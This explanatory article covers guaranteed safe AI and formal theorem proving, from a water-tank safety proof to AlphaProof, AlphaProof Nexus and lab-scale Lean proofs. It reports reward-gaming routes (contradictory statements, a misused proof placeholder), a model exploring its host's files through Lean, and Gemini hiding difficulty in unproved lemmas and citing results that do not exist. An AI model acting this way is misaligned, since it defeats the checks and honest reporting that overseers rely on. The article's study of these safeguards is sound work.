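# Frontier AI labs' formal reasoning teams and guaranteed safe AI

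## What guaranteed safe AI asks for and what proof tools supply

Guaranteed safe AI is a family of approaches to AI safety that pair an AI system with a proof that it meets a safety requirement. A computer can check the proof, which holds relative to a mathematical description of the system's surroundings. The approach extends an older engineering practice, formal verification, in which engineers prove that a program or device meets a mathematical specification for every permitted input, whereas ordinary testing covers only the inputs someone thought to try. Formal proofs take experts a long time to write, but the frontier labs (the companies that train the most capable general AI models, such as Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic) now have AI systems that write them. The labs built these systems, such as Google DeepMind's AlphaProof, mostly by working on mathematics.

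David Dalrymple and sixteen co-authors named guaranteed safe AI and gave it a general definition in 2024. The group included the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell as well as specialists in formal verification. They intended the approach for AI with a high degree of autonomy or general intelligence, and for AI used where a failure could be very damaging.

### The 2024 proposal

The definition has three components. A *world model* is a mathematical description of how the AI system's actions affect its surroundings. A *safety specification* is a mathematical statement of which effects are acceptable. A *verifier* produces or checks a proof that the system meets the specification relative to the world model.

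The world model is necessary because harm lies in outcomes, and a rule about outcomes needs some account of what each output leads to. A rule about the outputs alone would not need a world model. The model needs only as much detail as the specification calls for, but it has to represent uncertainty, both where the probabilities are known and where there are several possibilities that cannot be assigned probabilities. It can differ from the AI system's own learned picture of the world, so nobody has to extract that picture from a neural network. Dalrymple and colleagues expect that AI would have to write most of the world model, ideally in a form people can read.

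A specification might require that the system never communicate outside certain channels, never copy itself to other computers or never change its own source code. People could write such requirements by hand, or a learning algorithm could produce them.

The result is a guarantee that the system's effects stay within the specification if the world behaves as the model describes. In the most demanding version, the verifier proves this outright. Where that is too hard, it may instead prove that the probability of failure stays below a stated bound, or that the system approaches compliance as it gets more data or computing power.

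Dalrymple and colleagues claim that with enough effort the approach could plausibly work fairly soon. They think it needs no fundamentally new insight, and that better versions of existing techniques, with language models among the tools, may be enough. They say progress in automated theorem proving would make the required proofs much easier to get. Critics doubt that anyone can write a specification that is both achievable and sufficient.

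### A tank that must never overflow

A water tank is the classic small example in verifying systems that control physical processes, and Mitsch and Platzer (2016) work through it in full in *ModelPlex*. A digital controller sets the net flow $f$, in litres per second, into a tank that holds at most $m$ litres and currently contains $x$. The controller measures the level, picks a flow, and acts again after at most $\varepsilon$ seconds. Between decisions, the level changes at exactly the chosen rate, $x' = f$, and cannot fall below zero. These assumptions make up the whole world model. The specification is $0 \le x \le m$ at all times.

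The controller must also obey a rule about which flows it may pick:

$$-1 \le f \le \frac{m-x}{\varepsilon}$$

The lower limit comes from the drain, which removes at most one litre per second. The upper limit is the room left in the tank divided by the longest possible wait until the next decision. If the tank holds 100 litres and the controller acts at least once every ten seconds, then at 95 litres the rule allows a net inflow of up to 0.5 litres per second, which would bring the level to exactly 100 after ten seconds.

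The theorem, slightly abbreviated, is

$$(0 \le x \le m \;\wedge\; \varepsilon > 0) \;\rightarrow\; [(\text{control};\,\text{flow})^*]\,(0 \le x \le m)$$

The star means "repeated any number of times" and the square brackets mean "after every possible run of". The whole formula means that if the tank starts within its limits, it stays within them, however long the controller runs and whichever permitted flows it picks.

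The proof follows the level through one cycle. After $t$ seconds the level is $x + ft$. If $f$ is zero or negative, the level has not risen. If $f$ is positive, then since $t$ is at most $\varepsilon$, the level is at most $x + \frac{m-x}{\varepsilon}\cdot\varepsilon = m$. So a cycle that begins within the limits ends within them, and by induction so does every later cycle. The proof covers every tank size, every starting level and every sequence of permitted choices, which testing could not do.

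The other half of the specification, that the level never drops below zero, holds only because the model excludes negative levels by assumption. The controller does not enforce it, since the rule lets it go on draining an empty tank.

The specification is also weaker than it may look. A controller that never moves any water satisfies it, and so does a tank that stays empty forever. *Monotonic Safety for Scalable and Data-Efficient Probabilistic Safety Analysis* (2021) analyzes a similar system, in which several draining tanks share one water source, but it counts both running dry and overflowing as failures. Neither proof can show which specification is right, because that depends on what the water is for.

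Suppose a real tank's sensor reads 93 litres when the tank holds 95. The rule then permits an inflow of 0.7 litres per second, which over ten seconds brings the total to 102 litres, 2 more than the tank can hold. The same amount spills if the sensor is exact but the controller acts four seconds late with the inflow at 0.5 litres per second. The theorem remains true in both cases, but it applies only to a tank with an exact sensor and a controller that acts on time. Mitsch and Platzer list further departures from the model: faults, valves that do not deliver the flow they should, and the idealised equation, which neglects the effect of the water level on the flow. They write that "all bets are off" if the real system does not fit the model.

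Engineers can narrow this gap in two ways. The first is to put the uncertainty into the model. In the system with several tanks, a machine-learned sensor reports each tank's level with a random error that is larger in the middle of the tank than near the edges. Because the readings are random, the guarantee becomes the probability of a failure within a given time.

They can also monitor the running system. Mitsch and Platzer use the proof to derive a monitor that checks each control decision and each measured level against what the model allows. If either does not fit, the monitor triggers a fallback action that they have proved safe. This still assumes a limit on how far reality can deviate from the model between measurements.

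The monitor matters for AI because the tank theorem holds for any controller that follows the rule, however it selects its actions. If the monitor enforces the rule, the theorem applies even to a neural network that nobody understands. *The KeYmaera X Theorem Prover*, which describes the software that produces such monitors, mentions their use to constrain unverified controllers, including ones that learn by trial and error.

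The method has also worked beyond textbook examples. *HyPLC* (2019) reports a case study on a water-treatment testbed. The researchers translated the testbed's existing controller code into a mathematical model, and verification showed that the controller could let the tank levels leave their limits. They tightened the conditions that govern the flow, proved the corrected version safe, and translated it back into code for the controller. A further theorem shows that the safety proof still holds for the translated code.

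### Why an untrusted author can write a trusted proof

The tank proof fits in a paragraph, and a reader can check it by hand. Proofs about larger systems are far too long for that, so people use a proof assistant, such as Lean or Rocq, which is software for writing statements and proofs in a form that a computer can check. A small program inside the proof assistant, called the kernel, accepts or rejects each proof.

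In Lean and Rocq, a proof is an expression in a programming language, and the statement it proves is that expression's type, a label for the kind of thing the expression is. For example, a proof of "A implies B" is a function that turns any proof of A into a proof of B. The Rocq documentation explains that the kernel is a type checker, which checks whether the expression has the type that corresponds to the theorem. *What is the kernel?*, a guide to Lean's internals, lists the small set of parts this requires, including names, expressions, a store of earlier definitions and theorems, and the operations that determine whether two expressions amount to the same thing.

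People seldom write these expressions by hand. They use tactics, small programs that search for a proof or fill in routine steps. A tactic may be complicated and full of mistakes, but as the Lean reference manual points out, these mistakes do no harm because the kernel still checks whatever the tactic produces. Logicians call this design principle the de Bruijn criterion. It means that to believe a proof, you only need to trust the small checker, however the proof was found. Peano Lab's course text *The kernel and the De Bruijn criterion* explains that some provers get the same protection by letting other code create theorems only through a few trusted functions. Lean and Rocq instead produce a finished proof that someone else can check again. Lean can export its proofs for this purpose, and its kernel is small enough that outsiders can write their own checker.

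The arrangement is useful because finding a proof is much harder than checking one. For systems that mix digital decisions with continuous physics, such as the tank, no algorithm can settle every safety question. Mitsch, Passmore and Platzer (2014), in *Collaborative Verification-Driven Engineering of Hybrid Systems*, point out that finding proofs remains difficult even where a complete algorithm exists, as it does for the arithmetic of polynomial inequalities. In the worst case, the computation required grows doubly exponentially, and models with tens or even hundreds of variables are not uncommon, so experts have to contribute their own ideas.

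The tank is a small example of where a proof needs ideas. Its proof relies on a property that stays true through every cycle, and the specification happens to be one. In a harder system, someone has to invent a stronger property, and Mitsch and colleagues say that their own software's automatic search for it may fail. Once the proof exists, a checker only has to compare each step with fixed rules, without repeating the failed attempts that came before.

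An AI system that writes proofs has the same role as a tactic. It can guess, make mistakes or even try to deceive, and the kernel still checks the result by the same rules. People have long needed this kind of help with interactive proof, which *Claude Can (Sometimes) Prove It*, by the formal methods company Galois, describes as slow and error-prone even for experts.

In September 2026, Anthropic published a complete Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, which showed how much an untrusted author can now prove. The theorem states that $a^n + b^n = c^n$ has no solution in positive whole numbers when $n$ is greater than 2. A human proof has existed since the 1990s, but mathematicians expected its translation into Lean to take years. Dozens of agents running Anthropic's model Claude finished in eleven days. They proved 30,300 theorems and used 29,500 of them in the final proof, which is 13 million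 lines long. DAPLab (2026), the Columbia University group whose members helped build the project's platform, says that is more than five times the size of Mathlib, Lean's main library of mathematics.

The proof assistant is designed so that nobody has to read all 13 million lines. According to Anthropic's technical report, the only Lean that humans wrote was the one-line statement of the theorem. A reader who wants to know what the agents proved can start from that line and the definitions behind it, and rely on the kernel to check the rest. This requires the checker to be sound. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) presents a bogus proof of the same theorem that passed as checked because of a bug, which has since been patched.

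### What automated proof leaves open

Dalrymple and colleagues' optimism about theorem proving has held up well. But automated proof helps directly with only one of their three components, the verifier. It does not supply the other two, the world model and the specification.

The need for a correct statement is easy to overlook with Fermat's Last Theorem, because mathematics already supplies one. Whole numbers are exactly what their definition says they are, and mathematicians had agreed on the question for centuries before any machine worked on it. An AI system that runs a power grid or advises patients has no ready-made statement to prove. Someone has to write down how the grid or the patient responds and which responses are acceptable. A kernel cannot compare either description with the world, so it will accept a valid proof even if the description is wrong.

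Proof tools help somewhat here, though indirectly. A failed proof attempt can expose an unsafe design or a missing assumption, as it did at the water-treatment testbed, but the tools cannot reveal that a stated assumption is false. A proof about a program also may not hold for the program as it runs on a machine. *Type Checking in Lean 4* notes that a proof about a Lean program requires trust only in the kernel, while confidence in the compiled program also requires trust in the compiler.

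Proof tools can serve quite different purposes. One is *capability use*, which means using them to train a model or to show what it can do. The Fermat proof is an example, since it is evidence of Claude's ability and nobody's safety depends on the theorem.

*Assurance use* means using proof tools to establish that a deployed system meets a requirement someone relies on. Galois notes that engineers have used proof assistants this way for cryptographic libraries, compilers and operating systems.

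The frontier labs' formal reasoning teams have shown their strength mainly in using formal proof to advance AI capabilities, while guaranteed safe AI would use it for the most ambitious kind of assurance. These teams can automate much of the verifier's work. To build guaranteed safe AI, they would also have to want to apply that automation to systems people depend on, and they or someone else would have to write the world models and specifications that give the proofs their meaning.

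## How the labs' proof-finding systems work

In July 2024, a system built around Google DeepMind's AlphaProof became the first AI to reach a medal-level score at the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), the leading mathematics contest for school students. General-purpose models have since overtaken AlphaProof, but it remains the clearest example of a system learning to prove theorems mostly from a proof checker's feedback. *Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning* (Hubert, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) describes how it works.

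### A proof as a game for one player

AlphaProof treats proving as a game. A position consists of the established facts and remaining goals that Lean displays at a given point in the proof. A move is a tactic, which AlphaProof writes as text. Lean runs the tactic and returns the new position. The game ends when no goals remain or the computing budget runs out.

This makes proving a case of reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error to collect more reward. In AlphaProof, every tactic costs one point:

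$$r_t = -1, \qquad G_t = r_t + r_{t+1} + \dots + r_{T-1} = -(T-t)$$

The return $G_t$ is the total reward from step $t$ until the proof is complete at step $T$. A position seven tactics away from a finished proof has a return of −7, so a higher return means a shorter proof.

Some tactics split a goal into several independent subgoals $s_1, s_2, \dots$, all of which need a proof. The return is then the lowest one among the subgoals:

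$$G(s) = \min_i G(s_i)$$

If two subgoals take 3 and 5 tactics, the return is −5, because only the longer branch counts. An even split into 4 and 4 would score −4. Adding the branches together would give both splits a score of −8. Hubert and colleagues point out that taking the minimum return encourages the system to split a problem into parts of similar difficulty.

The player is a neural network with 3 billion parameters, which is small for a language model. Given a position, it proposes tactics and estimates the return. A search algorithm adapted from AlphaZero, the company's system for chess and Go, uses both outputs to build a tree of possible proofs. At each position $s$ it follows the tactic $a$ with the highest score:

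$$Q(s,a) + c(s)\,\pi(a \mid s)^{1/\tau}\,\frac{\sqrt{\sum_b N(s,b)}}{N(s,a)+1}$$

The first term favours tactics that seem to lead to a short proof. If the estimated number of remaining steps is $n$, then $Q = 0.99^{\,n-1}$, which is 1 for a proof one step away and about 0.61 for a proof fifty steps away. The second term favours tactics that the search has rarely tried. Here $N$ counts earlier tries, $\pi$ is the probability that the network assigns to the tactic, $\tau$ flattens those probabilities and $c$ controls how much the search explores. When a goal has split into subgoals, the search picks the one that seems hardest, because the whole branch fails if any subgoal is unprovable.

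### Eighty million practice problems

A prover needs many different statements to practise on, and people had written relatively few in Lean. Google DeepMind produced more through autoformalisation, which means using AI to translate ordinary mathematical text into a proof assistant's language.

Experts first translated about 2,500 problems into Lean by hand, and the team trained a version of the language model Gemini on them. This translator then produced new translations of problems that already had a correct one, and AlphaProof tried to prove that the two were equivalent. The successes became further training examples, about 70,000 in the end. Over the course of the project, the translator turned about 1 million problems into about 80 million Lean statements.

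Many of these translations were wrong. When experts judged the translator on 50 olympiad problems, it got 60% right at the first attempt, but only a third of the combinatorics problems. These errors did little harm in training, because a mistranslated problem is still a precise statement that AlphaProof can practice proving or disproving. The same error rate would be unacceptable in safety assurance, because proving a mistranslated requirement doesn't show that the intended one holds.

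Before it practised on these problems, the network learned to predict text from a large body of code and mathematics, and then to imitate about 300,000 steps from human proofs in Lean's library Mathlib. The main training then ran in a loop:

1. A scheduling program picks a statement and tells a copy of the prover either to prove it or to disprove it, with equal probability. It favours statements that are new or that the prover solves only some of the time.
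2. The prover searches until it finds a proof or disproof that Lean accepts, or until its budget runs out. The scheduler raises the budget for statements that have defeated it before.
3. The system adds the steps of each accepted proof or disproof to its training data and discards the failed attempts.
4. The network trains on these steps, mixed with some human ones. It learns which tactics worked and how many steps remained at each point, and the improved network guides the next searches.

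The main training loop took about 80,000 TPU-days, equivalent to running 4,000 of Google's AI chips (TPUs) for 20 days. Producing the practice problems took another 100,000 TPU-days.

By the end of training, AlphaProof had proved or disproved most of its practice statements. The final version solved about 30% of past olympiad problems with 300 steps of search, and earlier versions could not match that even with far more steps.

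### Why a proof checker is hard to cheat

The penalty of one point per tactic only rewards short proofs. Lean checks whether they are correct, and the network learns only from proofs and disproofs that Lean has accepted. This filter is stricter than what developers have for most other kinds of work.

Suppose a company trained an AI system to write controllers for the water tank, and rewarded every program that kept the level within its limits in a thousand test runs. Training would favour any program that passed those runs, including one that detects the test conditions and works correctly only under them, or one that overflows the tank from a starting level the company didn't test. If the company instead rewarded a proof that the controller works from every permitted starting level, neither program would be rewarded, because there is no valid proof that either one does.

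Rewards for mathematics in ordinary language have a similar weakness. Developers can compare the final answer with a known one, but a wrong argument may reach the right answer. They can also have another AI model grade the reasoning, but that model may miss a persuasive mistake. A kernel checks each step of a proof against fixed logical rules, so persuasive wording doesn't affect the result and no known answer is needed.

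The remaining ways to cheat lie outside the proof steps. One is to exploit a faulty theorem statement. If a theorem's assumptions contradict each other, anything follows from them, so a prover can be rewarded without solving the intended problem. Hubert and colleagues found such statements in a public benchmark and had to correct them before using it.

The software around the kernel is another possible weak point. While AlphaProof works on one subgoal, its Lean environment fills the others with a temporary placeholder that counts as a proof. A prover that learned to use the placeholder itself could "prove" anything. The designers therefore hid it from the prover and added a final check. The standard version of Lean runs on the complete file, and another command confirms that the proof relies only on Lean's three standard axioms. Provers do try to exploit this software. *h1* (2026) reports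 that its model used its Lean session to explore the computer's files. The team ran the experiments without internet access or any existing solutions on the machine, and told the model so to discourage further attempts.

The kernel can also have bugs. *Formal Conjectures* (2026), which describes a public collection of open problems written in Lean, counts a problem as solved only if the kernel accepts the proof without forbidden axioms. It adds that this depends on the kernel being sound, and cites an exploit that Lean's developers have since fixed. Still, the kernel is a small program, so people can find and fix a bug once for everyone, whereas a weak set of tests has to be strengthened separately for every task.

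### Extra training for a single problem

AlphaProof can use more computing power on a hard problem by searching for longer or by going back into training. Google DeepMind calls the second option test-time reinforcement learning. Gemini writes hundreds of thousands of variants of the problem, such as simpler cases, generalisations and possible intermediate steps. AlphaProof then trains on these variants and the original until it solves the original or reaches its computing limit.

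Hubert and colleagues tested both methods on 258 past olympiad problems, leaving out geometry, and on 189 problems from the Putnam competition for undergraduates:

| Method | Computing power per problem | Olympiad problems solved | Putnam problems solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search only | 2 TPU-minutes | 33.2% | 27.9% |
| Search only | 12 TPU-hours | 43.7% | 39.4% |
| Extra training | 50 TPU-days | 53.9% | 45.5% |
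| Extra training | 500 TPU-days | 58.3% | 56.1% |

Computing power grows 360,000-fold from the top row to the bottom, while the share of solved problems roughly doubles. Hubert and colleagues report that, with the most computing power, AlphaProof solved 75.7% of the olympiad problems in number theory but only 20.3% of those in combinatorics.

At the 2024 olympiad, AlphaProof solved three of the six problems, including the hardest, which only five human contestants solved. A separate system, AlphaGeometry 2, solved the geometry problem. Two expert judges gave all four solutions full marks, for a total of 28 points out of 42, a silver-medal score one point short of gold. Each of AlphaProof's solutions took two to three days of extra training, far longer than the contestants had.

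Experts translated the five non-geometry problems into Lean by hand, though they could not translate one of the combinatorics problems during the first day. The judges had agreed to manual translation because they cared mainly about whether the system could solve formally stated problems. In a side experiment, the automatic translator successfully translated the three problems that AlphaProof went on to solve.

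Some of the problems, such as "find all functions with this property", ask for an answer as well as a proof. Gemini guessed 500 answers to each, and AlphaProof spent up to ten minutes searching for a disproof of each guess. It disproved 99% and 98% of the wrong guesses for two of the problems it solved, but only 7% for the hardest one.

### General models take over the search

Language models soon became good enough at both mathematics and Lean to direct the work themselves. *Automated Conjecture Resolution with Formal Verification* (2026) lists several systems that followed AlphaProof. Two of them solved all twelve problems of the 2025 Putnam competition, and one of those two, Numina-Lean-Agent, is open source. According to Aarhus University, where one of the mathematicians behind Google DeepMind's newer system works, the strongest provers are now typically frontier language models inside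 an "agentic harness". A harness is a program that lets a model work in many steps and use tools such as Lean.

*Advancing Mathematics Research with AI-Driven Formal Proof Search* (Tsoukalas, Kovsharov and colleagues, 2026) presents that newer system, AlphaProof Nexus. A person gives it a Lean file that contains a theorem's statement, the definitions it needs and, where the proof should be, the placeholder "sorry", which lets the file compile with the proof missing. Markers in the file show which parts the system may edit, so it cannot change the theorem unnoticed.

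The simplest version, the basic agent, runs many copies of one loop. Gemini 3.1 Pro reasons about the problem and edits the file, Lean compiles the result, and any error message goes back to Gemini, which tries to fix the mistake. If gaps, marked "sorry", remain at the end of a session, Gemini records its findings in a comment, and the next session starts from there. Once no gaps are left, a separate program checks that the proof compiles, leaves the theorem unchanged and adds no extra axioms.

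The full version also lets Gemini call AlphaProof to fill individual gaps, and the copies share a pool of partial proofs. Lean can only check whether a proof is finished, not which unfinished attempt is most promising, so a cheaper Gemini model ranks the attempts by how plausible, clear and original they look. Errors in this ranking don't put the proof's correctness at risk, since the ranking only affects where the system searches next.

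One problem it solved shows how the parts work together. The problem concerns sums of two whole numbers, one with only the digits 0 and 1 in base 3 and the other with only those digits in base 4. Mathematicians had asked since 1996 whether these sums make up at least some fixed share of the whole numbers up to $n$, however large $n$ becomes. In the published example, Gemini guessed that they do not and broke the proof into four goals. AlphaProof proved three but failed on the one that contained the main difficulty. Gemini flagged this step as too large and divided it. The new goals included showing that some powers of 3 lie very close to powers of 4 and that the sums leave gaps at those sizes. After a few more edits, AlphaProof proved the rest.

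Tsoukalas and colleagues ran the full version on 353 open problems from the Formal Conjectures collection, all posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős and his collaborators, and it solved nine. After each success, experts checked that the Lean statement matched the original question. For two problems, the system's proofs showed that the word "density" in the original was ambiguous. The team settled on the intended meaning, and the system solved the corrected versions too. It also proved 44 of 492 conjectures from an online encyclopedia of number sequences.

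For the number sequences, Gemini wrote the Lean statements. The system first had to prove that each formal definition produced the correct first few terms of the sequence, a check that catches some mistranslations with little extra work. People also reviewed the statements of the conjectures that the system went on to prove.

The team then ran the basic agent on the nine solved Erdős problems, and it solved all of them. The full version cost two to five times less on two of the harder problems but about twice as much on most of the others. Neither AlphaProof on its own nor the basic agent with smaller Gemini models solved any. This suggests that most of the ability now comes from the general model, although the comparison is somewhat unfair because AlphaProof ran without its extra training on variants.

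Gemini often moved the whole difficulty of a problem into one unproved lemma that merely restated the theorem, even when instructed not to. It also left gaps that it described as known results from the literature, but those results turned out not to exist. A busy reader might miss either flaw in an ordinary written proof, but in Lean the gap remains marked with "sorry", the placeholder for a missing proof, and the proof does not count.

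### Fermat's Last Theorem: translating a known proof

A general-purpose model produced Anthropic's formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. Anthropic describes the model as an internal research model roughly comparable to Claude Fable 5.1. It generated about six billion tokens (pieces of text) during the eleven-day run.

Besides the one-line statement of the theorem, people supplied a few hints about priorities, such as which major result to finish soon. They also supplied the mathematics indirectly, since the proof builds on Mathlib and follows a published account of the argument that Andrew Wiles and Richard Taylor completed in the 1990s. According to Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat’s Last Theorem in Lean*, it also adapts 106 files from two earlier Lean projects. Kevin Buzzard leads one of those projects at Imperial College London and has a five-year grant to formalise the same theorem. In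 The Next Web's *The man paid to prove Fermat by hand says Claude did it*, Buzzard takes the result as evidence of what formalisation can now do but says it reveals nothing about mathematics.

The first attempts failed because the agents lost track of the state of the project and stopped working together effectively. The run succeeded after Anthropic moved it to the platform Prove2Me, which keeps a graph of theorem statements and their dependencies. An agent can work on any statement, assuming that the statements it depends on are true, while other agents prove those. This let dozens of agents work at once without any of them having to keep the whole proof in memory.

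If a statement in such a graph is false, no agent can prove it, and everything built on it has to wait or change. Agents therefore usually checked that a statement was true before anyone worked on it. On the last day, one agent approved a false lemma, and another found a counterexample by computing a case that the first had only argued about. The reviews saved time, but the theorem's correctness did not depend on them, because Lean would have rejected any proof of the lemma.

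When Prove2Me marked the theorem as proved, this meant only that each of the 29,511 statements followed from the ones directly below it. To show that the statements fitted together, the team recompiled all of them outside the platform and then built them as a single Lean project, which would have failed if any gap or non-standard axiom remained. A separate tool, the comparator, confirmed that the theorem matched a reference statement written with Mathlib alone and ran the entire proof through Lean's kernel again. Finally, nanoda, an independent version of the kernel in a different programming language, accepted the proof, so a false step could have passed all of these checks only if both kernels had a bug.

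### Navier–Stokes: finding the proof first

OpenAI's agents had no existing proof to translate when they started on the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the Millennium Prize Problems. The problem is whether the standard equations of fluid flow can break down, with speeds that grow without limit in a finite time. *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (OpenAI, 2026) describes how the agents proved that this can happen for a fluid that starts at rest and moves under a smooth outside force.

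OpenAI's researchers steered this search more than Anthropic's steered the Fermat run. The official problem has four versions, two confirming that the flow stays smooth and two refuting it, and the researchers gave these to separate groups of agents. They also set easier problems, including one about the Euler equations, which describe a fluid without viscosity. When about 100 agents solved that problem in roughly 50 hours, the researchers moved agents from the other Millennium problems to Navier–Stokes and gave them the Euler solution. Later they used OpenAI's coding tool Codex to collect the most useful ideas from each group and pass them to the others.

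The successful group had about 10,000 agents, which could message each other ideas and run code. They reached a proof about 88 hours after the first agents started. Another model, GPT-6 Astra, then took 17 hours to write and check a Lean version.

AlphaProof used Lean at every step, whereas OpenAI's account mentions using it only after the agents had an argument to translate. A model that searches in ordinary mathematical language can explore an idea before working out every detail. But a long argument may contain a subtle mistake, which translating it into Lean can reveal. Quanta Magazine reported that the Lean check gave mathematicians confidence in the result.

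OpenAI does not explain how it checked that the Lean statement matches the official problem. This check matters more here than for Fermat's theorem, which can be stated using only whole numbers, addition and powers. A formal version of the Navier–Stokes problem has to define smooth flows, forces and finite energy, and an error in any of these definitions could change what the theorem means.

### What carries over to software and machines

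The basic loop of these systems is the same for any subject. A model proposes a step, and if a checker returns an error, the model repairs the step. Proofs about programs can use the same proof assistants, with the same kind of error messages. The systems could also make it practical for engineers to prove a wider range of properties. As Galois explains, some industrial verification relies on automatic solvers, which need so little computation that Amazon can run them a billion times a day in its storage security controls, but which handle only questions in a simple logical language. Interactive proof assistants can express far more, but they have required human labour that these systems could reduce.

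Decomposition should also carry over, because programs already consist of separate functions, and each function can have its own specification. An agent can then prove something about one function by assuming that the functions it calls meet their specifications, much as the Fermat agents relied on statements that others had yet to prove. AlphaProof's training in disproof is also useful, because an engineer who sees a safety claim disproved learns that the design or the claim needs to change.

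AlphaProof Nexus can also search for a design and its proof together. In one project, Tsoukalas and colleagues asked it to prove that an optimisation algorithm converges at a certain speed, but left the algorithm's schedule of step sizes blank. The system found a new schedule and proved that it works. An engineer could similarly leave the tank's inflow limit blank and ask for a provably safe value, though the request would have to rule out the useless answer of zero.

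Mathematics has the advantage of a mature library, Mathlib. AlphaProof Nexus has succeeded mostly in fields that Mathlib covers well, and another system had to handle olympiad geometry in place of AlphaProof because Mathlib lacked the terms to state many of the problems. Agents can now build missing parts of a library themselves. In the Fermat run, Claude had to define and develop several areas of modern number theory that Mathlib did not contain, but textbooks and papers already described those areas in detail. A company's internal software or a hospital's equipment often has no comparable description, so agents formalising it would have to work from code, incomplete manuals and the memories of the people who built it.

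Unlike mathematical statements, software also changes with every release, and updating its proofs could take a lot of work. Anthropic reports that when the team moved the Fermat proof to a newer version of Lean and Mathlib, 26% of the proof files changed and 19% needed individual repair, even though the theorem was the same. Agents can make such repairs, but for software in use they would have to do so repeatedly, and sometimes the specification would have to change too.

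Proofs that take little effort to produce may help with the specification. In a comment on *The part of Navier-Stokes no one is talking about* (2026), a reader argues that they make it much easier to revise a statement and try again. An engineer who can get a proof overnight can read what the theorem guarantees, notice that it permits an empty tank, and ask for a proof of a better theorem the next day.

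## The labs' advantage in computing power, staff and model access

An engineer who wants a proof overnight needs chips to run a prover, people who can write the statement and steer the agents, and a model strong enough to find the argument. The frontier labs have plenty of all three. Outsiders can rent or hire more of these resources than the labs' best-known results suggest, but they mostly cannot use the newest models before release or inspect the internals of any closed model.

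### What AlphaProof would cost to rent

AlphaProof's main training loop took 80,000 TPU-days, which is 1.92 million TPU-hours. Google also rents TPUs to the public, and its on-demand list prices have run from about $1.20 per chip-hour for the economical v5e to about $4.20 for the faster v5p. At those rates the loop would cost an outsider between $2.3 million and $8.1 million. The same prices give the rest of the bill:

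| Work | TPU-days | At $1.20 an hour | At $4.20 an hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main training loop | 80,000 | $2.3 million | $8.1 million |
| Producing the practice problems | 100,000 | $2.9 million | $10.1 million |
| Extra training on one problem, largest budget | 500 | $14,400 | $50,400 |
| Longest search on one problem, no extra training | 0.5 | $14 | $50 |

These figures are rough, since the chips differ in speed as well as price. Training and practice problems together cost between $5 million and $18 million. A big customer would negotiate a discount, but would also have to pay for salaries and all the experiments before the final run.

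Some public programmes could afford a second AlphaProof. Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) gave £59 million to Safeguarded AI, a programme built around Dalrymple's proposal, though it later cancelled the machine learning funding. The budget was about $77 million at $1.30 to the pound, and a second AlphaProof would have cost 7% to 24% of that. According to ZenML's *Formal Verification and Verified AI for Mathematical Reasoning at Scale* (2025), a case study of the start-up Axiom Math, the United States spends about $250 million a year on mathematics research, and Axiom alone has raised $200 million.

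The cost estimates above cover training AlphaProof's own small network and running Gemini to translate problems, but not training Gemini, which is far more expensive. Stanford University's AI Index estimated that the computing for Gemini Ultra, Google's largest model of 2023, cost $191 million, more than ten times the higher estimate for AlphaProof.

Outsiders can avoid that cost by paying to use a finished model. *A Minimal Agent for Automated Theorem Proving* (Requena, Letson and colleagues, 2026) describes a prover that runs on Claude Opus 4.5 and costs an average of $12.60 per problem, including failures. Open research problems cost more. Tsoukalas and colleagues put the cost of AlphaProof Nexus at a few hundred dollars per problem. It solved nine of 353 Erdős problems, so if the average was $300 and failures cost as much as successes, each solution cost nearly $12,000. OpenAI reported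 a cost of under $2,000 for each of ten long-standing problems, at the token prices of its public model GPT-5.6 Sol, but as Willison (2026) points out, it did not say how many other problems it had spent that much on without success.

The Fermat run was bigger, at six billion output tokens. Anthropic does not sell the model it used, but at Claude Opus 4.5's list price of $25 per million, those output tokens would cost $150,000, and input tokens would add to that. A hobbyist could afford smaller formalisations. Anthropic researchers used three personal Claude subscriptions to formalise Vinogradov's theorem, that every sufficiently large odd number is a sum of three primes, and the agents finished in three days. PaulHoule's *Autoformalization Project Achieves 130,000 Lines of Topology in Two Weeks Using LLMs* summarises a project that translated much of a standard topology textbook for about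 $100, using ChatGPT 5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5.

Checking very large proofs also requires powerful hardware. When Buzzard tried to compile the Fermat proof, the computer ran out of memory. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on Buzzard's blog, reports that Anthropic then lent him a machine with 96 cores and 500 gigabytes of memory. Cloud companies rent out such machines by the hour, so the hardware requirement is more an inconvenience than a barrier. Still, in this case Buzzard depended on the company whose proof he was reviewing.

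### Where the people went

Teams that build provers are small. Hubert and colleagues number fewer than forty, and the minimal agent's five authors all work at Axiomatic AI, a company in Barcelona. *The Classification of Finite Simple Groups, formalized in Lean*, by Cureton, Ilin and colleagues, lists 31 contributors to Axiom's largest project. Besides the principal investigator, 26 worked on engineering and eight on mathematics, including four who did both.

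Bhavik Mehta, one of that project's four core contributors, also co-wrote the AlphaProof paper. Among his AlphaProof co-authors, Julian Schrittwieser moved to Anthropic, David Silver left to found the start-up Ineffable Intelligence, and Paul Lezeau co-wrote SafeVerify, a public script that checks whether a submitted proof proves the stated theorem.

However, many stayed. At least seven AlphaProof authors, including Thomas Hubert and Aja Huang, signed the 2026 paper on AlphaProof Nexus as Google DeepMind staff. Google DeepMind therefore kept working on formal proof, although ZenML's case study says that the formal mathematics teams there and at other labs dissolved or changed focus for non-technical reasons. The case study relays Axiom's view of its competitors, and Axiom has an interest in seeming more committed than they are. The claim may still be accurate for other labs, or for the original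 AlphaProof team as a unit.

Christian Szegedy co-authored the guaranteed safe AI proposal, which argues for proofs as a safety measure, and has also worked in industry. He led early research on autoformalisation at Google and co-founded Elon Musk's lab xAI in 2023. After leaving xAI in 2025, he founded Math Inc., a start-up built around formalising mathematics, whose agent Gauss translates mathematics into Lean.

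Universities supply the labs with tools as well as people. DAPLab lists four people as builders of Prove2Me, the platform that rescued the Fermat run. One of them, Tianyi Peng, leads a group at Columbia and also works at Anthropic. The platform is open to others, so outside teams can use it too.

People who can program Lean's own machinery, as opposed to writing proofs in it, are particularly rare, according to ZenML, which makes them hard to hire. Axiom sells checking as a service so that even a frontier lab would not need a team of them. But Lean specialists cannot supply everything a safety proof needs. Someone who knows what a power grid must never do probably works for a grid operator, and a lab would have to find that person just as anyone else would.

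### Four kinds of access to a model

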